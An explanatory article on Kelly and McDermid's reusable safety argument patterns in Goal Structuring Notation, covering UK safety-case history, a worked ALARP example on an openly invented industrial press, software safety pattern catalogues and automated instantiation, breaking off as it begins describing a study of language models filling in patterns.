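# Safety argument patterns: Kelly and McDermid's reusable structures for safety cases

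## What a safety argument pattern is and how it is written down

A safety argument pattern is a reusable outline of an argument that a system is acceptably safe. It has blanks for the facts of a particular system and comes with notes on its purpose, where it applies and what remains to do after the blanks are filled in. Tim Kelly and John McDermid, computer scientists at the University of York, developed the idea in the late 1990s, when British engineers were already writing such arguments for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants and copying a good deal from one project to the next. Other engineers have since written patterns for software, and AI researchers have proposed similar outlines for their most capable systems.

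### Safety cases

Engineers use patterns to build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, points out that absolute safety is unattainable, so the argument has to show that the system is safe enough by some agreed measure. He also points out that almost anything, even a house-brick, is unsafe in the wrong setting.

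British regulators came to require safety cases largely after accidents. Nuclear plants needed them early, as a standard condition of the licences required under an Act of 1965. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) traces the wider approach to the Robens inquiry of 1972, which held that whoever creates a risk must control it, and that regulators should set goals and let operators decide how to meet them. An explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people in 1974, the Seveso disaster in Italy followed in 1976, and from 1984 manufacturers handling dangerous substances had to write safety reports. On 6 July 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people and destroyed a North Sea oil platform. Under regulations introduced in 1992, nobody could lawfully run an offshore installation after November 1995 unless the Health and Safety Executive had accepted its safety case, as the Executive's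 *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) explains.

This put the burden of argument on operators, and many argued badly. Kelly had reviewed a number of safety cases and often found hundreds of pages of analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. He wrote that a company could have a document called the Safety Case and still have no safety case. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid had described the same problem in *Safety Case Development* (1995). They had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the reasoning, though it was often convincing once they had done so.

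### Drawing the argument

York addressed this by drawing the reasoning as a diagram, in what became Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) gives the current shapes. It comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association of safety engineers. A goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Context boxes hold the information that fixes what a claim means. Ovals hold assumptions, marked A, and justifications, marked J. Arrows with solid heads lead from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads lead to its context.

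In *Safety Case Patterns* (1998), Kelly and McDermid introduce the notation with a small example in which two goals support the top goal, "Control System is Safe".

The first goal is that the engineers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated every identified hazard. Context boxes point to the hazard analysis that supplied the list of hazards and to the document that sets tolerable rates. The goal then splits into a claim for each hazard. The claim for H1 is that it has been eliminated, and the evidence is formal verification (mathematical proof about the design). The claims for H2 and H3 are that their probabilities are below 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻³ per year, respectively. The evidence for both is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A justification notes that 1 × 10⁻⁶ is the limit for catastrophic hazards.

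The second goal is that the developers built the software to the integrity level (the grade of rigour in development) that the hazards require. They built the primary protection system to level 4 and the secondary one to level 2, with process records as evidence.

A reader can now point to a weak step in the argument. The working group reprints the example in a fuller form and notes that one might reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that levels 4 and 2 are right for these hazards. In that version, one oval states without support that the allocation is correct and complete, and another contains the assumption that the engineers have found all the hazards. The group states that GSN documents an argument but does not establish its truth.

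### The trouble with cut and paste

Long before patterns were available, engineers reused arguments by copying text from the previous project's safety case into the next. Kelly and McDermid list six problems with this practice.

Two of the six problems with informal reuse are dangerous. A passage that was right about one system may rest on an assumption that doesn't hold for the next. And if someone later finds a fault in the argument, nobody can trace which other safety cases contain a copy of it. The other four problems have more to do with cost and management. Engineers miss arguments they could have reused. Reuse is ad hoc, so a project manager can't plan around it. Teams argue the same point in subtly different ways for no good reason, which weakens a company's claim to have a mature process. Finally, the company has nowhere to record its best practice, so the knowledge is lost.

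Kelly and McDermid offer this as an observation and don't count how often any of it happened. It fits the 1995 paper, where Wilson and colleagues found that companies building several systems of one kind repeated much of the same material but seldom reused it systematically, and that a few key people usually kept the whole safety case in their heads. Wilson and colleagues thought the arguments in safety cases of the time were normally sound but hard to see, and therefore expensive to maintain.

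### Courtyards and software

The remedy came from architecture by way of programming. The architect Christopher Alexander tried to write down what makes some buildings and streets pleasant, so that others could reuse principles that good builders followed without stating them. Kelly and McDermid reproduce an example in his style that compares two courtyards. People pass through the "living" courtyard, which has a seat facing something to look at, such as a fountain, and light and a view through the far exit. The "dead" courtyard has three solid walls and gives people no reason to enter.

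Programmers adopted the idea to write software that is easy to maintain and extend. In *Design Patterns* (1995), Erich Gamma and three co-authors also documented every pattern under fixed headings, so that the reasons for a design were recorded with it. This documentation mattered more for safety, and Kelly and McDermid wanted the same. They wanted to provide parts and examples that engineers could adapt, each with its intent and limits recorded, rather than whole reusable safety cases or rules.

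The analogy with architecture is weakest in how success is judged. People who use a courtyard soon find out whether it works. Kelly and McDermid call a safety argument successful when it is correct, comprehensive and convincing, and they list approaches that have won certification among the things worth capturing. A regulator's acceptance is good evidence that an argument is convincing but weaker evidence that it is correct, because the accident that would refute it may be very rare.

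### Marks for what is missing

Ordinary GSN describes one system. To describe a whole class of arguments, Kelly and McDermid needed marks for the parts that vary. These are the marks in their present form:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Braces, as in {System X} | A blank that takes a fact about the actual system |
| Triangle under a box | To be instantiated: someone must still fill the blank |
| Hollow diamond under a box | To be developed: the claim still needs argument or evidence beneath it |
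| Diamond with a line across it | Both of these |
| Solid ball on a link, with a label such as *n* | One-to-many: the link repeats *n* times |
| Hollow ball on a link | Optional: the link occurs once or not at all |
| Solid diamond on branching links | Choice, for example one of three possible lines of support |

Filling in a blank and developing a claim are separate steps. Once an engineer replaces the placeholder in "{Hazard H} has been sufficiently mitigated" with a real hazard, the claim is specific, but nobody has yet given a reason to believe it.

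Matsuno and Taguchi (2011), in *Parameterised Argument Structure for GSN Patterns*, objected that GSN did not precisely define the expressions in braces, which made it hard for software to check that an engineer had filled them in consistently.

### The functional breakdown pattern

Kelly and McDermid's first illustration is a six-node pattern for arguing, one function at a time, that a system is safe.

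- G1, the top goal: {System X} is safe.
- S1, the strategy: argue that every safety-related function of the system is safe.
- C1, the context: the list of those functions, *n* of them. This list supplies the values for {Function Y}.
- G2, a goal that repeats *n* times: {Function Y} is safe.
- G3, a goal: interactions between functions are non-hazardous.
- G4, a goal: all functions are independent, so there are no interactions.

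The engineer needs G2 for every function on the list, and then either G3 or G4. In symbols, with the arrow read as "supports" and not as strict proof:

[G2(Y₁) ∧ G2(Y₂) ∧ … ∧ G2(Yₙ)] ∧ (G3 ∨ G4) → G1

The second bracket is there because functions that are safe individually can be unsafe together. Suppose that X is a car's braking system with three functions: slowing the car when the driver presses the pedal, easing the pressure on a wheel that has locked, and holding the car on a hill. G2 becomes three claims, one for each function, and each could be true of its function alone. But the anti-lock function releases pressure that the pedal function is applying, so the engineers can't claim that the functions are independent (G4). They have to use G3 and show that this interaction, and any other between the three, does no harm. G4 is the stronger claim, because functions that never interact can't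 interact dangerously. Where it holds, the engineers don't have to show that each interaction is safe.

C1 needs checking as carefully as G3. The argument covers only the functions on the list, so if the hazard analysis missed one, an engineer can complete every box without addressing it. Kelly and McDermid say in their text that the analysis must identify all functions affecting safety, but in the diagram C1 is only context, and there is no goal stating that the list is complete.

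### Why the notes are part of the pattern

Kelly and McDermid insist that a safety case pattern needs a description as well as a diagram like this one. The description has thirteen headings, adapted from Gamma and colleagues: name and classification, intent, "also known as", motivation, applicability, structure, participants, collaborations, consequences, implementation, example applications, known uses and related patterns. The diagram goes under "structure".

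*OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025), a machine-readable rendering of the current GSN standard, gives the purpose of each heading. Three of the headings do the most to guard against misuse. Applicability covers the circumstances in which the pattern holds, the assumptions behind it and the information an engineer must have before starting. Consequences covers the work that remains after the pattern is applied, including claims that still lack support and assumptions that someone must discharge. Implementation covers the order of work, known pitfalls and terms that people tend to misread.

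Kelly and McDermid insist on notes because a bare diagram is even easier to cut and paste than a paragraph, and it looks more authoritative. Without a record of where a pattern applies and, more importantly for safety, where it does not, they expected "ignorant and inappropriate use" on new projects. They print the functional breakdown diagram without its notes, so an engineer who copied it alone would lose the warning about a complete list of functions, which is in the surrounding prose. The prose also explains that an engineer needs only one of G3 and G4, since the diagram's key has no entry for choice. The paper's appendix has one pattern with full notes, for the ALARP principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable.

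Kelly and McDermid's advice on documenting patterns is now part of the Goal Structuring Notation standard. Version 3 introduced a "pattern definition", a minimum set of attributes that an author must declare alongside the diagram, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021).

### From York to a common standard

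Researchers at York first tried to apply the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of argument directly to industrial safety cases. The University of York's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)* recounts that their industrial users needed to show reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based methods for writing software requirements. The 1995 paper by Wilson and colleagues shows an early version of the notation, in which a goal was a "requirement, target or constraint" and not yet a claim that is true or false.

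Kelly and McDermid (1997) introduced patterns two years later in *Safety Case Construction and Reuse Using Patterns*, which they presented that September at SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety. *Safety Case Patterns – Reusing Successful Arguments* dates from April 1998, when it was presented at a colloquium of the Institution of Electrical Engineers (IEE) in London, according to the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Library*. The colloquium digest (IEE, 1998) includes safety case patterns among its topics. The ALARP pattern in the appendix, which Kelly created on 4 February 1997, is older than either paper.

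Kelly's 1998 doctoral thesis gave a step-by-step method for building GSN arguments. Some writers cite it as 1999, the year of its York report number. GSN users in industry and universities later agreed on a common definition of the notation, published on 16 November 2011 as the GSN User Community WG's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 1)*. Version 2 followed in January 2018. The current version is the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)*, published on 4 May 2021.

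Version 3 also defined "template" narrowly, as a special kind of GSN pattern for cases where one fragment of argument recurs many times. A template has no undeveloped elements, and a data table fills its blanks. The working group's example is fuel control software for an engine. The table lists three ways the software could contribute to fuel starvation and two ways it could contribute to fuel exhaustion, and a tool could expand the template into five separate claims. The example also includes a claim that the engineers have identified such contributions completely and correctly, which the functional breakdown diagram lacks. Papers on frontier AI use "template" more loosely, for a reusable outline of a substantial part of a safety case, which may leave many claims undeveloped.

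### The online catalogue

The Safety Critical Systems Club keeps a free online catalogue of 24 patterns, compiled from earlier publications. Some need updating to the latest standard. Seventeen of the 24 are software patterns, which belong to two families. One family includes a separate pattern for each way a software function can fail: by omission, by commission, too early, too late or with the wrong value. The other traces safety requirements through successive tiers of design.

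The remaining seven patterns differ widely in scale. The ALARP pattern organises the argument about all of a system's hazards. Control System Architecture Breakdown splits a safety goal across the parts of a generic control system. Fault Tree Evidence is much smaller and covers only the claims that a fault tree can support. Most could be used in any industry, but one is for arguing compliance with a single safety principle, defence in depth, from the British naval nuclear programme.

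In the catalogue, Diverse Argument and Safety Margin have identical statements of intent. Both are for arguments that inspire high confidence and withstand change and criticism. Only their tags differ. "Single point of failure" suggests that Diverse Argument supports a claim by several independent routes, so that the claim survives the loss of one. "Crumple zone" suggests that Safety Margin is meant to exceed the requirement, so that the requirement is still met if part of the argument fails. An engineer choosing between them would have to read the notes in the full entries.

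## The ALARP pattern worked through on one machine

Kelly and McDermid describe a functional breakdown pattern, which divides a safety argument by what the system does, and "Hazard Directed Breakdown Patterns", which divide it by what could go wrong. In the hazard-directed patterns, the argument is that the system is safe because the engineers have dealt with every hazard they identified. In *Introduction to Safety Cases*, Kelly (2011) based a whole safety case on this argument, with controls matched to the risk each hazard poses and evidence that the controls work.

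A hazard is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. Its risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. As in the control system example, the argument claims separately that each hazard has been dealt with. That could mean that the engineers removed the hazard or that they put up a warning sign. The ALARP pattern sorts hazards by risk and sets a different standard for each class.

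### The ALARP principle

British health and safety law generally requires anyone who creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under the Court of Appeal's 1949 decision in Edwards v National Coal Board, they must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is obviously proportionate.

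In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a measure goes ahead only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, the default is to adopt the measure, so a company may have to spend more than the benefit is worth. HSE adds that a risk can be ALARP and still lead to an accident.

### The structure of the pattern

The top goal is that the engineers have addressed the system's hazards in accordance with the ALARP principle. It rests on three goals, all of which must hold:

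- No intolerable risks are present in the system. If the engineers never found one, they cite the hazard log (the record of identified hazards, their risks and what was done about them) and go no further. Otherwise they argue hazard by hazard that they have either eliminated the hazard or reduced its risk to a tolerable level.
- All tolerable risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Each hazard needs three claims: it is necessarily present because of some positive benefit, the engineers have taken measures to reduce its risk, and further reduction would require disproportionate expense.
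- The risk from all remaining hazards is negligible. Each hazard needs one claim, that the engineers have shown its risk to be negligible.

A hazard that drops from intolerable to tolerable stays in the argument and needs the same three claims as any other tolerable hazard. Under the notes, engineers may also reduce an intolerable risk to negligible and argue for it on that basis.

Context boxes hold the list of hazards, the definitions of the three classes and the definition of "disproportionate". In the original, the wording in the boxes is more reliable than the notes, which sometimes cite the wrong label and in one place have "tolerable" where only "intolerable" makes sense.

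### An invented press

Kelly and McDermid marked the pattern's "Examples" section "TBD", and the only known use they name is a safety argument for an industrial press. The press described here and its figures are invented. One operator runs it and changes its tools. Its engineers call a hazard intolerable if the operator's yearly chance of dying from it is above 1 in 1,000, and negligible if it is below 1 in 1,000,000. They took these limits from HSE's limits for workers, which appear in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA).

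| Hazard | Yearly risk of death | Class | Claims to support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ram closes on the operator | 20 in 10,000, cut to 4 in 10,000 | Intolerable, now tolerable | 4 |
| Tool shatters and throws fragments | 1 in 10,000 | Tolerable | 3 |
| Hydraulic hose bursts | 3 in 10,000 | Tolerable | 3 |
| Ram drops during a tool change | 2.5 in 10,000 | Tolerable | 3 |
| Motor casing gets hot | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Negligible | 1 |
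| Pedal cable trails on the floor | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Negligible | 1 |

The engineers once rated the closing ram as intolerable, so they can't support the "no intolerable risks" goal by citing the log. They have to show that their remedy, a light curtain that stops the ram when a hand breaks the beam, brought the risk down to a tolerable level. That is one claim. The hazard is now tolerable, so it needs three more. The other tolerable hazards need nine claims between them and the negligible ones need two:

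(1 + 3) + (3 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 15

If the engineers had instead eliminated the closing-ram hazard, perhaps by having a machine feed the metal so that nobody reached in, one claim would replace those four and the total would be 12.

All 15 are still undeveloped goals. For the flying fragments, the engineers would argue that the press can't shape metal without putting hard tools under heavy load, and that the operator inspects the tools and replaces them on schedule. They would also argue that the cost of any further precaution would be disproportionate to its benefit, which is the hardest claim to support.

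### Testing a £40,000 guard

Suppose a guard around the tool would cost £40,000 and cut the yearly risk of being killed by fragments from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. The press will run for 25 years. To compare the guard's cost with its benefit, the engineers value each death prevented at £2 million.

- Deaths prevented: (1/10,000 − 1/50,000) × 25 = 0.002
- Value of the gain: 0.002 × £2,000,000 = £4,000
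- Ratio of cost to gain: £40,000 ÷ £4,000 = 10

UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view, uses the same method in an example about a chemical plant. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 240, but is expected only once in 100,000 years. Eliminating this risk for 25 years is worth £8,200. The checklist multiplies that figure by 10 to allow for gross disproportion, so the company might reasonably have to spend up to around £82,000.

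The guard's ratio is 10, so whether the company must fit the guard depends on how "disproportionate" is defined. The company can leave the guard out if its limit is 3, but with identical engineering it must fit the guard if its limit is 10, because the cost doesn't exceed that limit.

In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE says that it has no algorithm for gross disproportion and that the judgement depends on the case. It reports a rule of thumb from its evidence to the 1987 Sizewell B nuclear inquiry: a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, a since-withdrawn HSE note for inspectors of major-hazard sites, made the factor depend on the size of the risk. It was at least 1, and possibly 2, near the negligible end and at least 10 at the edge of intolerable. The risk from the fragments lies between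 those ends, where the note left the factor to professional judgement. UKOPA's 2026 guide recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline operators that have not set their own.

The official position is also changing. HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and now describes the 2001 version as historical, although it doesn't intend to change the principles behind its classes of risk. In November 2025, the UK's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce published 47 recommendations, one of which concerns the gross disproportion test. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects that recommendation to have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry. The government committed in March 2026 to implementing all 47, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026). A safety case therefore needs to record which definition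 the engineers used and when they used it.

The ratio also depends on the other inputs. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, in 2025 prices. That raises the guard's gain to £4,528 and lowers the ratio to about 8.8. But analysts often discount future benefits, and HSE's principles give an effective rate of 1.5% a year for safety. Discounting at that rate reduces the gain to about £3,750 and raises the ratio to about 10.7. A company with a limit of 10 would therefore have to fit the guard if it didn't discount the gain, but could refuse if it did.

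Both calculations leave out injuries, which UKOPA's checklist requires a company to count. Flying metal presumably injures people more often than it kills them. HSE values an injury that keeps someone off work for a week or more at £45,600. If the guard also prevented one such injury every 200 years, its benefit over its life would rise by £5,700, and the undiscounted ratio would fall to 3.9.

A close result shouldn't carry much weight here. According to the checklist, the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, so a ratio that exceeds the limit by less than that factor is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure, unless the company has already used the extreme value. With a limit of 3, the threshold is 9, which a ratio of 10 just exceeds and a ratio of 8.8 just misses.

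### What the cost claim has to cover

Kelly and McDermid's notes explain "disproportionate" as the point where further spending is no longer cost-effective, which is looser than the legal test. An engineer could easily take "cost-effective" to mean that benefits exceed costs, which amounts to a limit of 1 on the ratio of cost to benefit, and would then reject measures that British law requires.

The claim about expense also covers every further reduction in risk, not just the guard. Suppose a £5,000 mesh screen would halve the risk from fragments. Its gain would be £2,500 and its ratio 2, so a company with a limit of 3 would have to fit the screen even though it could refuse the guard. The engineers therefore can't support the claim just by showing that one expensive measure fails the test. They also need to show that they looked properly for cheaper ones.

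If the company does fit the guard, the guard becomes one of the measures taken, and the engineers have to make the claim about expense again for the remaining risk. At £2 million per death, removing that risk of 1 in 50,000 a year would be worth £1,000 over 25 years, so with a limit of 10 times the benefit, they could refuse any measure that cost more than £10,000.

This arithmetic may be unnecessary. HSE expects companies to start from established good practice and doesn't let them use cost-benefit analysis to argue against it. If the industry already fits such guards as standard, the company must fit one or show that its alternative works at least as well. The pattern has no box for good practice, so an engineer would have to think of adding one under the claim that measures have been taken.

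### Pitfalls in the notes

One of the three pitfalls Kelly and McDermid list is leaving a gap between the classes. Their notes suggest a scale from A to D, with A intolerable, B and C tolerable and D negligible. If the press's engineers defined only B as tolerable, a burst hose graded C would belong to no class, yet they would have 12 claims and a diagram that looked finished. The goal about negligible risk refers to "all remaining hazards", so it should cover the hose. But the claims beneath it cover only hazards that meet the definition of negligible, so they could all be true while the goal was false.

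Another pitfall is defining the classes in terms that don't match the hazard list. A limit in deaths per year is hard to apply to a list that grades hazards as "frequent" or "remote". The last pitfall is having no agreed point at which to stop reducing risk, so that teams put very different amounts of effort into risks of the same level. According to the notes, the definitions of "negligible" and "disproportionate" must also be consistent, because it would make no sense to force a risk below the level the company calls negligible.

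These warnings are sensible, but they deal mostly with whether the definitions fit one another and much less with whether the information that goes into the pattern is right.

### An incomplete hazard list

Like the list of functions in the functional breakdown, the list of hazards is only context. If the engineers overlooked the pressure that stays in the hydraulic system and can move the ram after the operator switches off the power, all 15 claims could be true and the press could still kill someone.

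The danger is greater when the engineers rely on the hazard log alone. The goal is that no intolerable risks are present, but a log that lists none shows only that nobody has identified any. Engineers can produce such a log more easily if they search less carefully.

Kelly and McDermid describe the list as containing all system hazards, and they insist that the three branches together address every identified risk. They don't ask for evidence that the search for hazards was thorough. The British pipeline regulations quoted in UKOPA's 2026 guide do require an operator to show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and separately that it has evaluated the risks.

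The argument for the press needs a similar goal beside the top one, supported by evidence of how the engineers searched for hazards. They could show that they examined every mode of operation, including cleaning, tool changes and shutdown, and that they compared their list of hazards with accident records from similar presses. An outside reviewer and the operator could then try to add to the list. This wouldn't prove the list complete, and probably nothing could. But if the evidence showed that nobody had examined the press with its power off, a reviewer would know to look for missing hazards there.

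### Wrong classes and risky totals

The notes address the risk classes more fully. They require the list to give each hazard's level of risk in a form that engineers can sort, and risk analysis for each claim that a risk is negligible. The weak point is the middle class, tolerable risks. The argument includes a claim that the closing ram's risk, once intolerable, is now tolerable. It has no such claim for the burst hose, because the engineers classed that risk as tolerable from the start. If they were wrong, they would be weighing costs against benefits for a risk that they should not accept regardless of the benefits. HSE's withdrawn note for inspectors put the uncertainty in accident frequencies at a factor of ten or more in some cases, enough to take the hose's risk from 3 in 10,000 to well above the intolerable limit. Adding a claim for each of the three hazards that its risk is below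 that limit, with a margin for uncertainty, would close the gap and bring the total to 18.

The notes contain nothing about adding risks up. The engineers applied HSE's limits to each hazard separately, whereas under UKOPA's guide they apply to the cumulative risk from all hazards. Applying the limits separately makes a hazard's class depend on how finely the engineers divide the list. An intolerable hazard of 12 in 10,000 becomes two tolerable ones if they enter it as two hazards of 6 in 10,000 each.

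A further goal should therefore state that the operator's total risk is acceptable. The argument for that goal would have to cover any effect of one precaution on another hazard, such as a guard that slows tool changes and keeps the operator under the ram for longer. Even without such effects, the press does not meet the goal. Its four tolerable hazards are each well below the limit of 10 in 10,000 per year, but together they add up to 10.5 in 10,000. The £40,000 guard would bring the total down to 9.7. A company that had refused the guard because of its cost would have to fit it or reduce the risk some other way, since UKOPA's checklist rules out using cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk.

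## Software patterns in use, and the objections to reuse

Software does harm only through the machine it controls, and its developers can introduce a dangerous mistake at any stage from the first requirements to the finished code. Kelly's first patterns had little to do with software, but in 2003 Weaver, then a doctoral student at York, wrote a set for it and designed the patterns to connect into a single argument. They are the family in the online catalogue with a separate pattern for each way a function can fail.

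Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue*, kept the idea of connected patterns but found three faults in Weaver's. Weaver concentrated on known failures of the design, which is only part of making software safe. The patterns dealt with tracing safety requirements at a single point, although developers reinterpret those requirements each time they add detail to a design. The structure was also too rigid for new technologies that might need a different argument.

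### The same four questions at every tier

Hawkins and Kelly's own patterns, most of which date from December 2008, follow the design downwards. They treat development as a series of tiers, such as architecture, class design (the division of a program into small working units) and source code. At each tier, the engineers have to answer four questions:

- Does the software meet its safety requirements?
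- Are those requirements right for this tier, and can a reader trace them to the tier above?
- Have the designers avoided introducing hazardous errors here?
- What could go wrong at this tier, and what have the designers done about it?

A project can have any number of tiers and use any development method. Every project must support the same claims, but each can do so in its own way.

There are five patterns. The high-level pattern divides the argument by hazard, then by each way the software could contribute to that hazard. The software contribution pattern follows each contribution down through the tiers. Two supporting patterns cover the transfer of requirements from one tier to the next and the hazardous failures that a new tier may introduce. The last pattern is a variant for grouping requirements when there are too many to handle individually.

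The central step repeats at every tier. Let A(r, n) mean that the design at tier n addresses safety requirement r, and let E(r, n) mean that there is direct evidence at that tier, such as a test result. Then, with the arrow again read as "supports":

E(r, n) ∨ A(r, n + 1) → A(r, n)

Engineers can offer evidence for a requirement at this tier, pass it down to the next, or do both. Two further claims, both optional, justify the step between tiers: that the requirements at this tier correctly capture those from the tier above, and that the designers have managed any new hazardous failures. Engineers may replace either claim with a bare assumption, though Hawkins and Kelly warn that this would significantly reduce the assurance.

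Unlike the ALARP pattern, the high-level pattern includes a goal that the engineers have identified the software's contributions to each hazard completely and correctly. They might support this goal by arguing that their fault tree analysis was rigorous. The list of hazards itself still rests on an assumption. Hawkins and Kelly accept this because only an analysis of the whole system can find the hazards, but they require someone to show at that level that the assumption holds.

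As with the ALARP pattern, the notes are less reliable than the diagrams. One set includes instructions to support goals that don't appear in its diagram, and several include recommendations to use an "argument justification" pattern that isn't among the five. Hawkins and Kelly also deferred detailed guidance on showing that the software satisfies a requirement, so the patterns help more with deciding what to prove than with deciding what counts as proof.

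### A vehicle without GPS

*Using a Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (Hawkins, Clegg and colleagues, 2011) reported two trials on real products. The first trial was on the Wildcat, an all-terrain vehicle that BAE Systems had adapted to drive itself off-road along a route marked by GPS. If the vehicle lost the signal, it could estimate its position from motion sensors, but the error in that estimate could grow without limit, for instance in a long tunnel. The vehicle might then hit an object it had already detected and planned to avoid.

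The team had a requirement that the moving vehicle avoid collisions, and a more detailed one that it keep to its last good path until GPS returned. Neither mentioned software, and the vehicle could have kept to its path using hardware, software or both. The researchers therefore had nothing to put in the blank for the software's contribution to the hazard, and had to write their own statement that the software fails to plan a safe path when the GPS signal is lost or blocked.

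From there they could derive requirements for the software. It should switch to the motion sensors when the signal drops out and stop the vehicle if the signal is missing for more than 30 seconds. Each decision brought its own risk, because the sensors become unreliable if the vehicle skids, and a stationary military vehicle may fall into enemy hands. The fourth question is meant to produce answers like these.

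The exercise covered one aspect of one hazard and stopped where the researchers would normally have presented evidence. It also concerned a prototype, and Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that a more mature product would be more likely to have a fault tree, which would have isolated the software's contribution anyway.

### A gap in the evidence for an aircraft

The other trial concerned an avionics system with two main software components. A controller performed the system's function, and a safety monitor checked every critical output and blocked any that would break a set of safety properties. The engineers had written these properties in Z, a mathematical language for specifying software. They planned to test or analyse the monitor at every tier, but this plan was less thorough than it looks because of what each check compared the software with.

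| Tier | Evidence | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Whole software system | System tests | The safety properties |
| Architecture | Module tests | The monitor's own specification |
| Class design | Unit tests | The class design |
| Source code | Static analysis (checking code without running it) | Proof annotations in the code |

Only the system tests check the safety properties directly. If the designers had misunderstood a property when they divided the monitor into classes, the code could match their design and pass every unit test without satisfying the property. Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the developers should restate the properties explicitly at each tier and show that their meaning had not changed.

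They call this an assurance deficit, a gap in knowledge that weakens confidence in a safety claim whether or not the system has a fault. They found another in the developers' search for new kinds of failure, which was fairly unstructured and covered only the architecture tier. The developers said that much of their effort went into general assurance rather than the specific ways their software could contribute to a hazard.

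These findings are useful, and the avionics team got them early enough to act on them cheaply, but they are weak evidence for the patterns. There were only two cases, the patterns' designers helped write the report, and no second team worked on the same systems without patterns. Hawkins and colleagues think the avionics deficits might well have been found only later without the patterns, but a competent reviewer with a different checklist might have found them just as soon.

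In their abstract, they also mention difficulties, particularly for users unfamiliar with the approach, but in their conclusion they cite the "relative ease" with which newcomers applied the patterns to the Wildcat. Those newcomers were researchers, so their experience may not carry over to a software team with a deadline.

No controlled study seems to have compared safety cases written with and without patterns. Neither trial measured safety. The trials support the modest claim that filling in a pattern can help people notice what they have left out.

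### Filling patterns by machine

Much of the work in using a pattern is clerical, and a computer can do it. The fuel control template from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group closely follows Hawkins and Kelly's high-level pattern. According to the template's table, the software could contribute to fuel starvation (fuel fails to reach the engine) through its management of distribution, pumps or the cut-off valve, and to fuel exhaustion (the fuel runs out) through monitoring or jettison.

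A tool would write the claims about the five contributions, plus a claim for each of the two hazards that its list of contributions is complete and correct. It would write those last two claims even if an engineer had forgotten the cut-off valve. The diagram would then show four contributions instead of five and still include a claim that none was missing.

The same table lists three hazards for a braking system, including a fire from overheated brakes. The contributions are all marked "TBD", so someone still has to analyse the brakes.

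Denney and Pai (2015), working at NASA's Ames Research Center, formalized this process mathematically in *Safety Case Patterns: Theory and Applications*. They define a pattern as a graph whose nodes are claims, strategies and so on, with labels marking the blanks, repeats and choices. Four operations turn it into a finished argument: filling in a blank, making a choice, copying a repeated section as often as necessary, and unrolling a loop, such as the one that takes Hawkins and Kelly's argument from tier to tier. The meaning of a pattern P, written ⟦P⟧, is the set of all finished arguments these operations can produce.

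Their algorithm reads a data table row by row. For each value, it creates the corresponding node, adds any fixed text that belongs between that node and the previous one, and attaches the result where the table specifies. Every blank has a type, so the software can reject a test result entered where a requirement belongs. This partly answers Matsuno and Taguchi's complaint that GSN had not defined its blanks precisely.

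Denney and Pai then sketch a proof that the algorithm is correct. If τ is a table with all the necessary data, then:

instantiate(P, τ) ∈ ⟦P⟧

The theorem guarantees a well-formed argument that fits the pattern, provided that every loop has a way out, data determines how often a section repeats, and no node in the finished argument has two parents. The table must also respect the pattern's types and limits on numbers. The theorem doesn't cover whether the table's entries are true, whether the list of hazards is complete, or whether a test supports the claim above it.

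If the table is incomplete, the algorithm produces a valid part of an argument but leaves out any node whose blank has no data. An engineer working by hand would leave that claim in place with a triangle under it, so a reviewer would see that something was missing. Denney and Pai mention an alternative design that keeps such nodes, still marked, which seems better for safety.

### Language models

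Tables and system models take work to prepare, but a language model might be able to fill in a pattern from ordinary documents instead. Odu, Belle and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). They took published patterns, and the arguments human experts had built from them, for an aircraft collision avoidance system, an underwater robot, an infusion pump and a messaging server. They used an eye-disease diagnosis system as a worked example. They rewrote each pattern as a list of logical statements so that the models could read it as text.

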